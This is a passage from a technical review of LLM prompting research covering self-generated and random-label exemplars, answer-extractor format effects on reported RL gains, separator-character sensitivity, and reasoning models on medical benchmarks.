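The studies above took their example questions from a dataset, but a model can also invent the questions and then solve them. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) instructed models to recall three to five related problems, solve them, and then solve the test question, all in one response. Across mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, this raised accuracy by an average of four points over methods that included few-shot prompts with hand-written reasoning. The model's examples also had the advantage of matching the test question's subject, such as probability, whereas the hand-written examples were the same for every question.

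The relevance of the examples was less important than it seemed. When Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant or Random*, asked GPT-3.5 to write random mathematics problems as examples instead of related ones, its score rose from 71.5% to 75.1% on GSM8K and from 33.3% to 36.3% on MATH. Even examples about biology did better than related mathematics problems. However, related examples had the best average score on a set of logic and language tasks.

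Qin and colleagues traced the result in mathematics to errors in the examples. They checked samples by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had solved 86% of its random problems correctly but only 62% of the related ones, which tended to be harder. They then moved the examples into the prompt and changed only the answers. Using GPT-4's answers, which were mostly right, raised the score, and using random numbers gave the worst results.

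This may be compatible with Chung and colleagues' finding that their models did well with reasoning that led to wrong answers, despite the apparent contradiction. A wrong answer that a model reached by its own reasoning still follows from the steps before it, unlike a random number. Chung and colleagues also compared wrong model solutions with human ones, not with correct solutions from the same model. Errors could therefore have done some harm in their experiment, as long as the other differences between human and model solutions outweighed it.

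In *Not the Example, but the Process*, Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026) questioned whether examples invented by a model help at all once they are in the prompt. They compared three conditions: no example, an example that the model wrote in the same response as its answer, and a self-generated example pasted into a new prompt. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 49.9% with no example, 54.6% when it wrote one in its response and 50.5% with a pasted one. The scores are low because the main experiments did not allow step-by-step reasoning. To rule out example quality as the reason for the gap, the researchers pasted the examples from the more successful condition into new prompts. GPT-4o's score rose only to 52.2%.

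Gwak and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mostly from the act of writing an example. The pattern was similar with chain of thought, though the differences were smaller. On MATH, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.4% with no example, 76.6% when it wrote its own and 72.9% with a pasted one. The evidence conflicts, because Yasunaga and colleagues had found pasted examples about as good as those written in the same response. Gwak and colleagues did not test human-written examples, so their results don't show whether people or models write better ones, but they do show that a model can gain little or nothing from a prompt full of examples it wrote earlier.

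### Possible reasons for the difference

GPT-4 may have done better with its own exemplars because they had more steps, which would have led it to write out more steps in its answers. *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) supports this for an older model, GPT-3.5, whose accuracy rose on all eight datasets when up to six steps were added to the reasoning in the exemplars. But *Large Language Models Leverage External Knowledge to Extend Clinical Insight* (2023) reports that shorter reasoning worked better on a medical exam, perhaps because longer reasoning contained more mistakes. That exam is closer in subject to MedQA than the eight datasets are, so adding steps may not improve a medical prompt.

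Length may matter even less for current reasoning models. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares solutions that follow the same plan at different lengths. For independently trained reasoning models, accuracy on MATH problems hardly differed between the longer and shorter versions. For Mistral-7B, which is not a reasoning model, the longer versions were about 8 points more accurate on GSM8K. This study concerns solutions written by models rather than examples in the prompt, but it suggests that the effect of length depends on the kind of model.

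Another proposal is that a model makes better use of text that resembles its own. Researchers often measure this resemblance by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the tokens in the text higher probabilities. Perplexity is exp(−L), where L is the average natural logarithm of those probabilities. If a model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4.

The most detailed evidence for this proposal comes from fine-tuning. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, found that solutions from language models had much lower perplexity than human ones, and that small models usually learned more from them. They also varied the amount of detail. These are the results for Mistral-7B on algebra problems from MATH:

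| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Average length in tokens | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 162 | 20.6% |
| GPT-4, answering in its usual way | about 328 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4, asked to work step by step | 452 | 23.9% |
| GPT-4, expanding the human solutions in detail | 484 | 22.3% |

The longest solutions did far worse than GPT-4's usual ones, so added detail alone does not explain the gain. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. However, GPT-4's usual solutions were twice as long as the human ones, which could account for some of their advantage. Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes a model's parameters, so a style that works well for training may not work as well in a prompt.

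Two results also suggest that familiarity is not a complete explanation. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lowered the scores of models that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In Chung and colleagues' shorter prompts, Qwen3-8B did better with a larger model's solutions than with its own, which should have been more familiar.

The remaining proposal is that experts skip inferences the model needs, as the clinicians may have done in the rib question. This is a separate explanation from length, since a long explanation that repeats the question can still omit the crucial step, and from familiarity, since a person could write out every inference in a style unlike the model's. The proposal fits the Medprompt examples well, but none of the studies above adds missing inferences while holding length and wording fixed. The proposal also does not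 easily explain why Qwen3 models did equally well with mismatched explanations in 16-exemplar prompts, though those models reason at length whatever the prompt contains.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The simplest way to separate author from length is to vary both on the same questions. Clinicians and the model would each write a short and a long explanation for every exemplar, with the same target lengths for both authors. This gives four prompts with identical questions and answers. The scores below are invented:

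| Author of the reasoning | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 84% | 86% |
| Model | 85% | 87% |

The Medprompt study roughly compared short explanations from clinicians with long ones from a model, which here gives a difference of 3 points. With all four scores, an evaluator can split it up:

- Effect of length = clinicians' long − clinicians' short = 86 − 84 = 2 points.
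- Effect of author = model's long − clinicians' long = 87 − 86 = 1 point.

In this example, the effect of the author is the same at both lengths. In a real experiment, it might depend on length. If the model's reasoning helped only when it was long, for example, no single number would describe the effect of the author.

The exemplars have to be selected in the same way whether a person or a model writes the explanations. The researchers could choose the questions before anyone writes an explanation, then have independent clinicians check every explanation for errors without knowing who wrote it. If an explanation fails, the researchers would drop that question from all four prompts. This removes the advantage that Medprompt's filter may have given GPT-4.

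Two more prompts would test the other explanations. In one, the researchers would lengthen the clinicians' short explanations by restating facts from the question, without adding inferences. If the clinicians' full explanations did better than these padded ones, the added inferences would be the likely reason. In the other, the model would reword the clinicians' explanations while keeping every step and roughly the same length. A gain from rewording would support familiarity if the checkers confirmed that the model had added no reasoning. The researchers should also measure perplexity to check that the rewording made the text more familiar. Perplexity measures this imperfectly, so *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) uses a modified version to choose training data.

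One set of five exemplars would not be enough. With 1,273 test questions and scores near 85%, the effect of who wrote the explanations, averaged over both lengths, would have a standard error of about 1.0 point if the four runs were independent. The difference in that effect between short and long explanations would have a standard error of about 2.0 points, so the experiment could easily miss a real difference of 2 or 3 points. Repeating it with 20 sets of exemplar questions, from several clinicians, would take about 100,000 answers for the four main prompts. It would also show how much scores vary between clinicians, which might be more than a model's advantage over the average clinician.

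## Does the prompt change the reasoning or only the reading of the answer?

A change of prompt can move a model's score by tens of percentage points, but the score alone doesn't show why. The model may reason better with one prompt, or it may only write its answers where the answer extractor looks for them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, shows how large the effect can be. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested it on five mathematics benchmarks with four prompts. The scores are percentages:

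| Benchmark | Four exemplars | R1 template | Qwen template | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 22.5 | 0.0 | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| MATH-500 | 61.6 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 69.0 |
| Minerva Math | 10.7 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 20.9 | 0.1 | 16.6 | 34.7 |
| Average | 23.8 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 38.2 |

The R1 template, from DeepSeek's work on reasoning models, describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering, with the reasoning and the answer in separate markers. The Qwen template has chat markers and an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The last prompt is the question alone.

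Liu and colleagues report a score of 0.2 for AIME with the question alone. This must mean 20%, because the average of 38.2 is impossible otherwise, and six correct answers out of 30 make exactly 20%. The AIME scores are imprecise, since one answer changes a score by 3.3 points and each score comes from a single greedy run. But the question alone also does better on the other four benchmarks, where it averages 42.7%, compared with 28.9% with exemplars.

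### Template mismatch

Base models often continue a question with more questions, so it is odd that one should do best when given only the question. Liu and colleagues offer a hypothesis based on Qwen's pretraining data, which included question-and-answer pairs from chat models. If Qwen's developers joined each question directly to its answer, the model would have learned that a solution usually follows a question with no template in between. Four exemplars or a set of chat markers would then make the prompt less like the text the model had learned from.

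Another of their tests is consistent with this. They gave several base models 500 questions from MATH and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every bare question. Llama and DeepSeek base models tried more often when the question came in the R1 template, the same template that brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average down to zero. Using that template for every model would therefore give a misleading comparison.

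Liu and colleagues call this a mismatch between model and template. To see whether the ability was still there, they trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with different templates, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Before training, its average score was 7.9% with the R1 template, 24.2% with the Qwen template and 33.1% with the question alone. After training on suitable questions, it reached about 40% with each of them. They conclude that the templates had suppressed an ability that training then restored.

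The recovery alone doesn't prove that the model could already solve these problems, because training could also have taught it new mathematics. Better evidence is that, with the Qwen template, the model did best after training on GSM8K. Those grade-school problems are far easier than the test questions and can hardly have taught the model how to solve competition problems, yet training on them nearly doubled the test score. With the R1 template, though, training on a narrow set of questions left the model at a lower level, so undoing a bad mismatch between template and model seems to take more than easy practice.

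The score of 0.0 remains hard to interpret. On MATH-500, a set of 500 questions from MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% with the bare question and 0.0% with the R1 template. A score of zero points more to a general failure, such as writing no final answer or writing it in an unreadable form, than to 500 separate mistakes in reasoning. The smaller model scored 21.2% on the same questions with the same template, so the template did not make every answer unreadable. To find out what went wrong, someone would have to reread the larger model's outputs and mark them another way.

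### Splitting a gain into answers and format

Lyu's method does this with stored outputs. It compares a base model with a version of it further trained by reinforcement learning, giving both the same prompt. The calculation is the same for comparing one model under two styles of worked example.

One of Lyu's examples is a question about a runner's average speed. The base model ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model ended by putting the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong. The reported gain, as Lyu calls it, is the trained model's lead over a whole benchmark with the usual extractor. The fixed-extractor gain is its lead with the more thorough fixed extractor. The format gain is the reported gain minus the fixed-extractor gain, and the format share is the format gain divided by the reported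 gain.

For multiple-choice questions, the fixed extractor first looks for a letter in a box. If there is none, it looks after phrases such as "the answer is", then for a line containing only a letter, and finally after the words "option" or "choice". If it finds nothing, the answer counts as wrong for either model. Lyu did not let it skip such questions, because skipping hard ones could raise a model's score.

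Lyu gave 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, to Qwen2.5-7B and a successor trained on mathematics. With an extractor that reads only boxed answers, the trained model scored 30.6 points higher. With the fixed extractor, it scored 9.8 points higher on the same outputs. The format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8 ÷ 30.6, or 68%.

Even the 9.8-point gain overstates how much the answers improved. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs but in only 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, a third extractor, from the Qwen developers' own evaluation code, found the correct answer. The base model had mostly written the chosen option on a line of its own, a form the fixed extractor doesn't recognise. Counting those 43 answers would add 8.6 points to the base model's score. With the Qwen extractor, the trained model's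 advantage was only 1.0 point, so using it as the fixed extractor would raise the format share to about 97%. With a fourth extractor, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", the trained model scored 1.8 points lower than the base model.

A more thorough extractor therefore gives a better estimate, though not an exact one. The fixed extractor can also fail in the other direction. In a small trial on Llama-3.1-8B, it scored the trained model 19 points below its base model because it could extract far fewer of the trained model's answers. Among the answers it did extract, the trained model was right slightly more often than the base model.

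### How much of the reported gain was format

Lyu repeated the calculation for four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, whose questions don't resemble the mathematics problems used in training. The main result covers 46 comparisons, each combining one pair, one benchmark, one prompt and one extractor. Lyu included a comparison only if the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's outputs, at similar rates for both.

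The reported gain averaged 22.5 points, and the fixed-extractor gain averaged 4.0. The format share, which is the sum of the format gains divided by the sum of the reported gains, was 82% (95% confidence interval 77% to 87%). The format gains came mostly from a change in where the models put their answers. Among outputs with a readable answer, 27% of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 58% of those from the trained models.

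Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced this result. To check, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the responses and a third settle their disagreements. Lyu gave them the question, the options and the response, but didn't tell them the correct answer or which model had written the response. The format share was 77% based on their readings, which agreed with the fixed extractor on 98.6% of the responses where it found a letter. They also found answers in about a tenth of all responses where it had found none, and those answers were correct more often for the trained models. No person has checked the readings, but the agreement makes it unlikely that the fixed extractor's rules explain the result.

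The 82% figure depends on which extractors Lyu checked. The format share was 85% and 83% for the two that read only boxes, but 56% for the Qwen extractor, which also searches the text. Three of the four pairs are Qwen models, and these account for nearly all the reported gain. Lyu generated new outputs, so the study doesn't give the format share of any published result. But published results may have the same problem. In the 18 recent releases Lyu surveyed, at least 13 of the 17 multiple-choice results of this kind came from extracting answers from generated text.

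In a larger pair, based on Qwen2.5-32B, almost none of the gain was format. The reported gains in nine comparisons added up to 94.0 points, of which 2.0 points, or 2.1%, were format gain. When the prompt asked for a box, the base model already wrote one in 99% of its outputs, so training could add few more. Other large models may still have the problem, since this pair also came from another laboratory and had a different kind of training. On mathematics questions, the smaller base and trained models also boxed nearly every answer, and extractors that read only boxes gave almost the same gain as the fixed one. These results show that a format gain requires a difference in where the two sets of answers are written.

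### Applying the method to two exemplar styles

An evaluator could apply the method to exemplar styles by comparing one model under two prompts instead of a base model and a trained one. Exemplars with different endings can produce a format gain even if their reasoning makes no difference. For example, re-marking GPT-4's outputs in the Medprompt study would show whether any of the 3.1-point advantage of its own exemplars over the clinicians' came from how the answers were read.

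One of Lyu's trials shows why unreadable answers need to be counted as a third outcome. With a prompt that asked for a boxed letter in a slightly different way, a base model gave no readable answer to 45% of MMLU questions, compared with 24% for its trained successor. The trained model scored 12.4 points higher with a fixed extractor. Most of that gain came from giving readable answers more often, since among readable answers the base model was right 55.8% of the time and the trained model 56.7%.

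An invented example shows how this could happen with exemplars. Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions after short exemplars written by people and after longer ones written by a model:

| Outcome | Human-written exemplars | Model-written exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the usual extractor finds it | 620 | 700 |
| Correct, but only the fixed extractor finds it | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong answer | 250 | 270 |
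| No final answer | 60 | 20 |

The reported score rises from 62.0% with the human-written exemplars to 70.0% with the others, a gain of 8.0 points. With the fixed extractor, the scores are 69.0% and 71.0%, a gain of only 2.0 points. The format gain is therefore 6.0 points, and the format share is 75%. The remaining 2.0 points may not reflect better reasoning, because the model also finished 40 more answers with the other exemplars. Among the answers it finished, it was right 72.4% of the time with those exemplars and 73.4% with the human-written ones.

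Those last two percentages don't measure reasoning cleanly either, because the model may not finish the harder questions. An evaluator could check the unfinished outputs to see whether the model ran out of tokens, started writing another question or ended its response without an answer. A higher token limit would help only in the first case.

### The dispute over low baselines

Whether a prompt hides a model's ability or only its answers has become important in research on reinforcement learning. If a base model's score is too low, training that teaches it to follow the evaluation format can look like training in reasoning. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers and argued that most of them had this problem, with base model scores well below those in official releases or standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than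 the base model had in a better test. The essay lists ways to raise the base model's score without training it, including using a suitable format, reading its answers more accurately, using the recommended sampling settings and adding few-shot prompts.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 28.8 points with rewards for correct answers and by 21.4 points with random rewards. The paper reported a score of about 49% before training. Chandak and colleagues compared this with the 64.3% that Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. If the trained models' scores are right and only the base model's is too low, the gain from rewarding correct answers falls to about 13.5 points and the gain from random rewards to about 6.

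A reader of the essay objected that a better test might raise both scores. If it added 15 points to both the base model and the trained model, the gain from training would stay at 28.8 points. Comparing one team's trained model with another team's base model can't rule this out. The essayists agreed that it would be better to test both models in the same way, but as far as they knew, the research teams had not released the trained models. They asked researchers to publish every output in future. They argued only that if different settings can raise a model's score without any training, it is doubtful that a similar gain from training shows better reasoning.

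The objection is sound and leaves the size of the gains in those papers unknown. The lower baseline is not necessarily a mistake. Liu and colleagues scored the same model at 50.6% on MATH-500 with the Qwen template, 61.6% with four examples and 69.0% with the question alone. Baselines of 49% and 64% are both plausible for this model, and the apparent gain from training depends on which one is used.

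Other evidence suggests that some of the gains are real. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested publicly released models using the same software and settings. Reinforcement learning made little or no significant difference to models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It did improve base models such as Qwen2.5-Math, although the results often fell short of the instruction-tuned versions. Scores on benchmarks with 30 or 40 questions also varied by up to about 15 points when only the random seed changed, so some published gains on these benchmarks could be chance.

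Lyu's results on mathematics support the same conclusion. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, in comparisons with a clear reported gain, the trained Qwen models gained 9.9 points on average with the fixed extractor, slightly more than the 8.7 points with the usual ones. Answers that the usual extractors failed to read therefore can't explain those gains, but a poorly matched prompt still could. If the template makes the base model reason worse, every extractor will give it a low score, so detecting the problem requires a second set of outputs from a different prompt.

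In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Another problem that worked well on its own was an algebra exercise about wind pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do all of it except reliably calculate a cube root at the end, and it is hard to see how practice on that exercise could teach geometry or number theory. The researchers think that correcting the format of the model's answers may explain the gains from some training problems and a large part of the gain from training on a full dataset.

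Liu and colleagues raised this model's score on MATH-500 from 33.0% to 61.8% just by removing the Qwen template. The two studies used different evaluation settings, so their gains can't be subtracted from each other. But a 29-point gain without any training makes it more plausible that much of the 38-point gain from training on one problem came from ability the model already had.

### Do small changes in layout alter the answers?

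Earlier research on prompt formatting found even larger effects than these. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that layout changes could move a model's score by up to 76 points on some tasks. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates exemplars, trying 30 options that included a comma, a hash sign and a line break.

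On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-tuned. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did better overall but still had a gap of 16.1 points. The researchers could make any of the three smaller models rank first by choosing the character.

GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 45.6 points, but that figure depends heavily on two separator characters. GPT-4o scored 33.0% when question marks separated the exemplars and 48.9% when colons did. With the other 28, it scored between 61.0% and 78.6%. The effects also varied between benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the gap was 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.5 for Gemma-2-9B.

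Hua and colleagues think that marking methods explain most results like these. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. When they marked multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the options, Gemma-2-9B's score on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point and the average was 90%. The judge's marks closely matched those of three students who marked a sample of the answers.

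The rankings became more consistent too. Hua and colleagues measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the four open models, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. So even with the judge, their order on GPQA still depended quite heavily on the template.

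With an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised the average score from 37% to 56%, so modern training is not the whole reason for the stable results. On MATH, a program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave scores about as stable as the judge's, which shows that stable marking doesn't always require a language model. MATH is also the benchmark most relevant to exemplar style, because Hua and colleagues used different worked examples with each template, though they didn't set out to compare styles.

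Su and colleagues' results contradict this less than they seem to. For the open models, they used the option-probability method that Hua and colleagues criticise. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. The models scored 47.7% and 69.7% in Su and colleagues' tests with the best separating character, and averaged 82.6% and 90.3% in Hua and colleagues' tests with the judge. The prompts also differed, so marking may not account for the whole gap. But the gap is much larger than any effect the separating character had on these models on this benchmark.

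Su and colleagues couldn't get GPT-4o's option probabilities, so they used its written answers. The first extractor they tried misread the answers, so they wrote a new one. Their results don't show how many answers the new one missed after question marks or colons. Cheng and colleagues found that even a carefully chosen extractor can make similar errors on zero-shot answers to GSM8K.

Another of their experiments suggests that the separating character changes what the model does with the prompt. In a dictionary task, Llama-3.1-8B had to find a key among the exemplars and give its value. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the character. The researchers then removed parts of the prompt to see how much each part affected the output. The correct key had 25% more influence when line breaks separated the exemplars than when spaces did. An extractor can't cause that difference, because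 it only acts after the model has finished. The model may have had trouble telling where one exemplar ended and the next began.

The effect of a simple fix is consistent with this explanation. When the researchers added a line to the prompt naming the separating character, Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's average on a test of everyday knowledge rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. The line contained no facts about the questions, so it could only have helped the models use what was already in the prompt or what they already knew.

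Hua and colleagues' own data also show that prompts can change answers without changing the average score much. People marked the model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The choice of template changed whether the answer was correct on 32% of the MATH questions and 48% of the GPQA questions. Gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others.

Hua and colleagues regard this level of agreement as high. It probably is high enough for comparing models, but someone testing whether a model can solve a particular problem could get a different result from a different template. Some of the variation on GPQA may also come from guessing, since a model that gives two options similar probabilities may switch between them for almost any reason.

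### Exemplars with random labels

If exemplars help a model mainly by showing it the task, they should help even when their answers are wrong. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested this by giving Llama base models exemplars with randomly chosen answers. The models had to judge whether a statement was true, such as a claim that a proposed solution to a GSM8K problem was correct. In the other two main tasks, they judged which of two replies to a user was better and assessed answers to questions that people often get wrong. Each exemplar was a statement followed by "True" or "False", with each label used in half of the exemplars.

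The researchers measured how much of the benefit of correct labels the random ones could provide:

Share recovered = (score with random labels − zero-shot score) ÷ (score with many correct labels − zero-shot score).

Across the three tasks, two exemplars with random labels recovered between 53% and 93%. For judging replies, one exemplar with a random label scored within one point of a few correctly labeled exemplars. For judging GSM8K solutions, four exemplars with random labels raised the score by about 10 points, to 61%. Adding more of these didn't help, but 16 correctly labeled exemplars reached 68%.

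A random label gives the model no information about which statements are true, so most of the improvement can't have come from learning the answers. It also can't have come from an extractor finding more answers, because the researchers compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token and so always obtained one. The exemplars must have made it clearer to the model that it was supposed to judge the statement. This is a third possibility besides better reasoning and better reading of the answer: the model already had the ability, but without exemplars it didn't treat the prompt as a request to use it.

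The layout of the prompt could obscure the task in the same way. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts from an earlier study ended in a space. In Llama's vocabulary, a word's token usually includes the space before it, so a separate space token rarely comes before a word and more often comes before a number. The model continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but when the prompt ended in a space, it began a sentence about a distance from Spain. Removing the space from the test prompts raised the zero-shot score slightly and the score with random exemplars by more.

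But random labels don't always help. In a fourth task, judging which blog posts men had written, the model scored about 75% without exemplars and significantly worse with randomly labelled ones. It may have understood the task already, in which case the wrong labels could only confuse it. Random answers also did harm in Qin and colleagues' experiment, but those answers contradicted worked solutions, whereas the labels in these tasks came with no reasoning to contradict. The results therefore show that exemplars can bring out an ability without supplying correct answers, but not whether wrong or badly written reasoning is harmless.

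Correct labels still did 7 points better on GSM8K, but Shrivastava and colleagues' next experiment suggests that this gain didn't come from something the model learned from them. They had the model label the statements itself, used those labels in new exemplars, and repeated the process. They also required the labels to be consistent, so that two different answers to the same problem couldn't both be true. This recovered 83% to 100% of the benefit of correct labels. The model's own labels can't contain facts it didn't already have, although the consistency rule adds some information about which answers can be true together.

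Fine-tuning on about 2,000 statements gave a similar result. Labels from the best of these methods recovered at least 91% of the benefit of correct labels. With about 30,000 statements, correct labels raised the scores by roughly another 10 points, but the model's own labels mostly brought no further improvement and sometimes made training collapse. Shrivastava and colleagues think this many correct labels probably teach the model something new, whereas the smaller training sets mostly bring out what it can already do.

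## Do worked examples still matter for stronger models?

Instruction-tuned and reasoning models usually need only an instruction to respond in the way the evaluator wants, so worked examples may add little. On familiar mathematics and medical questions, examples have mostly stopped helping strong models. But several reasoning models scored lower with examples than without them, so a few-shot benchmark can still understate what such models can do.

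### Zero-shot prompts against eight exemplars

Cheng and colleagues compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and 5,000 from MATH. Their stronger models included versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with up to 72 billion and 70 billion parameters respectively. They also tested some very small recent models and two older ones, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B. Every prompt asked for the final answer in a box.

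On GSM8K, the eight worked examples that Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 at first gave higher scores than a zero-shot prompt. But the evaluation software took the last number in the output as the answer, and a model may write another number after boxing its answer. In one case, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the software extracted 12. Once the software extracted the boxed answer instead, the zero-shot prompt scored highest.

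That comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers applied the new extractor only to the zero-shot outputs, and the old one may have missed some correct few-shot answers too. In later experiments they used the new extractor for both, and the zero-shot prompt still matched or beat eight exemplars in most comparisons. They tried seven ways of choosing exemplars from the training questions, including at random and by similarity to the test question. On GSM8K, a few prompts with four or six exemplars beat zero-shot by about 0.2 points, which is two or three questions. On MATH, nearly all the few-shot prompts did worse than zero-shot.

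In another test with the old extractor, the researchers first replaced the exemplars' questions with "xxx", then the reasoning as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is" and the answer. The score fell each time, and with everything replaced it returned to the original zero-shot level. Exemplars that kept only the closing phrase and the answer still helped a little, although they contained no mathematics. Much of the exemplars' apparent benefit therefore came from their effect on the format of the model's answers.

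Exemplars did improve the answers of some weaker models. With the new extractor, they significantly raised the scores of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B. But two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, did best without them. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model needs exemplars, since the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B needed them and the newer, smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't.

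### Better exemplars and damaged ones

Cheng and colleagues tested whether short exemplars from 2022 were too crude for a model like Qwen2.5-72B by replacing them with solutions written by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model from the same developer, or by DeepSeek-R1. Both kinds generally gave higher scores than the standard eight exemplars but seldom beat the zero-shot prompt. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B on MATH with six exemplars from Qwen2.5-Max.

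The Qwen2.5 models generally scored lower with the standard exemplars than with model-written ones. In the Medprompt study, GPT-4 likewise scored lower with the clinicians' exemplars than with model-written ones. On benchmarks that still use a few-shot prompt, the style of the exemplars could therefore lower even a strong model's score, although removing the exemplars would usually have worked at least as well as improving them.

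The researchers then damaged the exemplars by replacing half of the words with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most cases the score did not fall significantly. Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced than with the exemplars intact. A model that was learning how to solve problems from the exemplars should have done worse when they became unreadable.

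Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars. They also measured attention, the weights that control how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes a new one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the exemplars received little attention while the model wrote its answer. This is weaker evidence than the results from damaged exemplars, because text with a low attention weight can still affect the output.

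### Reasoning models on medical exams

*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, on the exams where Medprompt had raised GPT-4's score. o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with no exemplars, while GPT-4 had needed the full Medprompt method to reach 90.2%.

Adding five examples to the prompt significantly lowered o1-preview's MedQA score, averaged over three runs. Both prompts used the same template, so the template can't explain the drop. On the other benchmarks the researchers tested, examples had mixed effects but lowered scores on average. Medprompt's voting step still raised the score on every benchmark.

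The researchers suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model, but they couldn't check because OpenAI hides o1-preview's reasoning. The examples also couldn't have improved the score much. At 96.0% accuracy, the model was getting only about 51 of the 1,273 questions wrong, and some of those questions have errors in the answer key or lack necessary information.

A reasoning model may not need to see a chain of thought, but other parts of the prompt can still change how much it reasons. When the prompt described an emergency and asked for a quick answer, o1-preview used fewer reasoning tokens than when the prompt told it to take its time, and its accuracy tended to be lower.

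Developers gave similar advice about these early reasoning models. According to Nori and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 guide recommended against asking for a chain of thought, and warned that few-shot prompts or extra retrieved text might not help and could do harm. *From Harm to Help* reports that DeepSeek tested its reasoning models without examples because it was concerned that the standard few-shot prompts lowered their scores.

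### DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as exemplars

These results may have occurred because the exemplars were worse than the reasoning model's own work. *From Harm to Help* tested this using long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 as exemplars. For each test question, a program searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the closest matches and put them in the prompt. The researchers tested three small Qwen3 models and two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

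All five models, including the larger 32-billion-parameter model, did worse with exemplars. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 difficult problems from an American high-school competition, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, one exemplar lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and three lowered it by 4 to 8.

The researchers averaged five runs, so one answer changes the score by 0.67 points instead of 3.3, but all the runs used the same 30 questions. If we treat the answers as independent, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of up to 5.8 points. A 6-point fall in one model could therefore be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for falls of 16 or 35 points, especially as every model lost accuracy on both benchmarks.

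The length of the exemplars may have contributed to the losses. The AIME exemplars averaged about 6,100 tokens of reasoning plus 750 for the written answer, so three would take up over 20,000 tokens. The researchers limited the prompt and output together to about 32,000, which would leave roughly 11,000 for the test question and the model's work. Some of DeepSeek-R1's solutions were longer than that. A model that ran out of space would have had to answer before it finished reasoning, and the losses would grow with each added exemplar. Length is less likely to explain the losses with one exemplar, which left about 25,000 tokens.

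### Copying and failed transfer

The researchers separate the process into two stages. Let x be the test question, z the reasoning that the model writes, y its final answer and D the exemplars. Then

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D).

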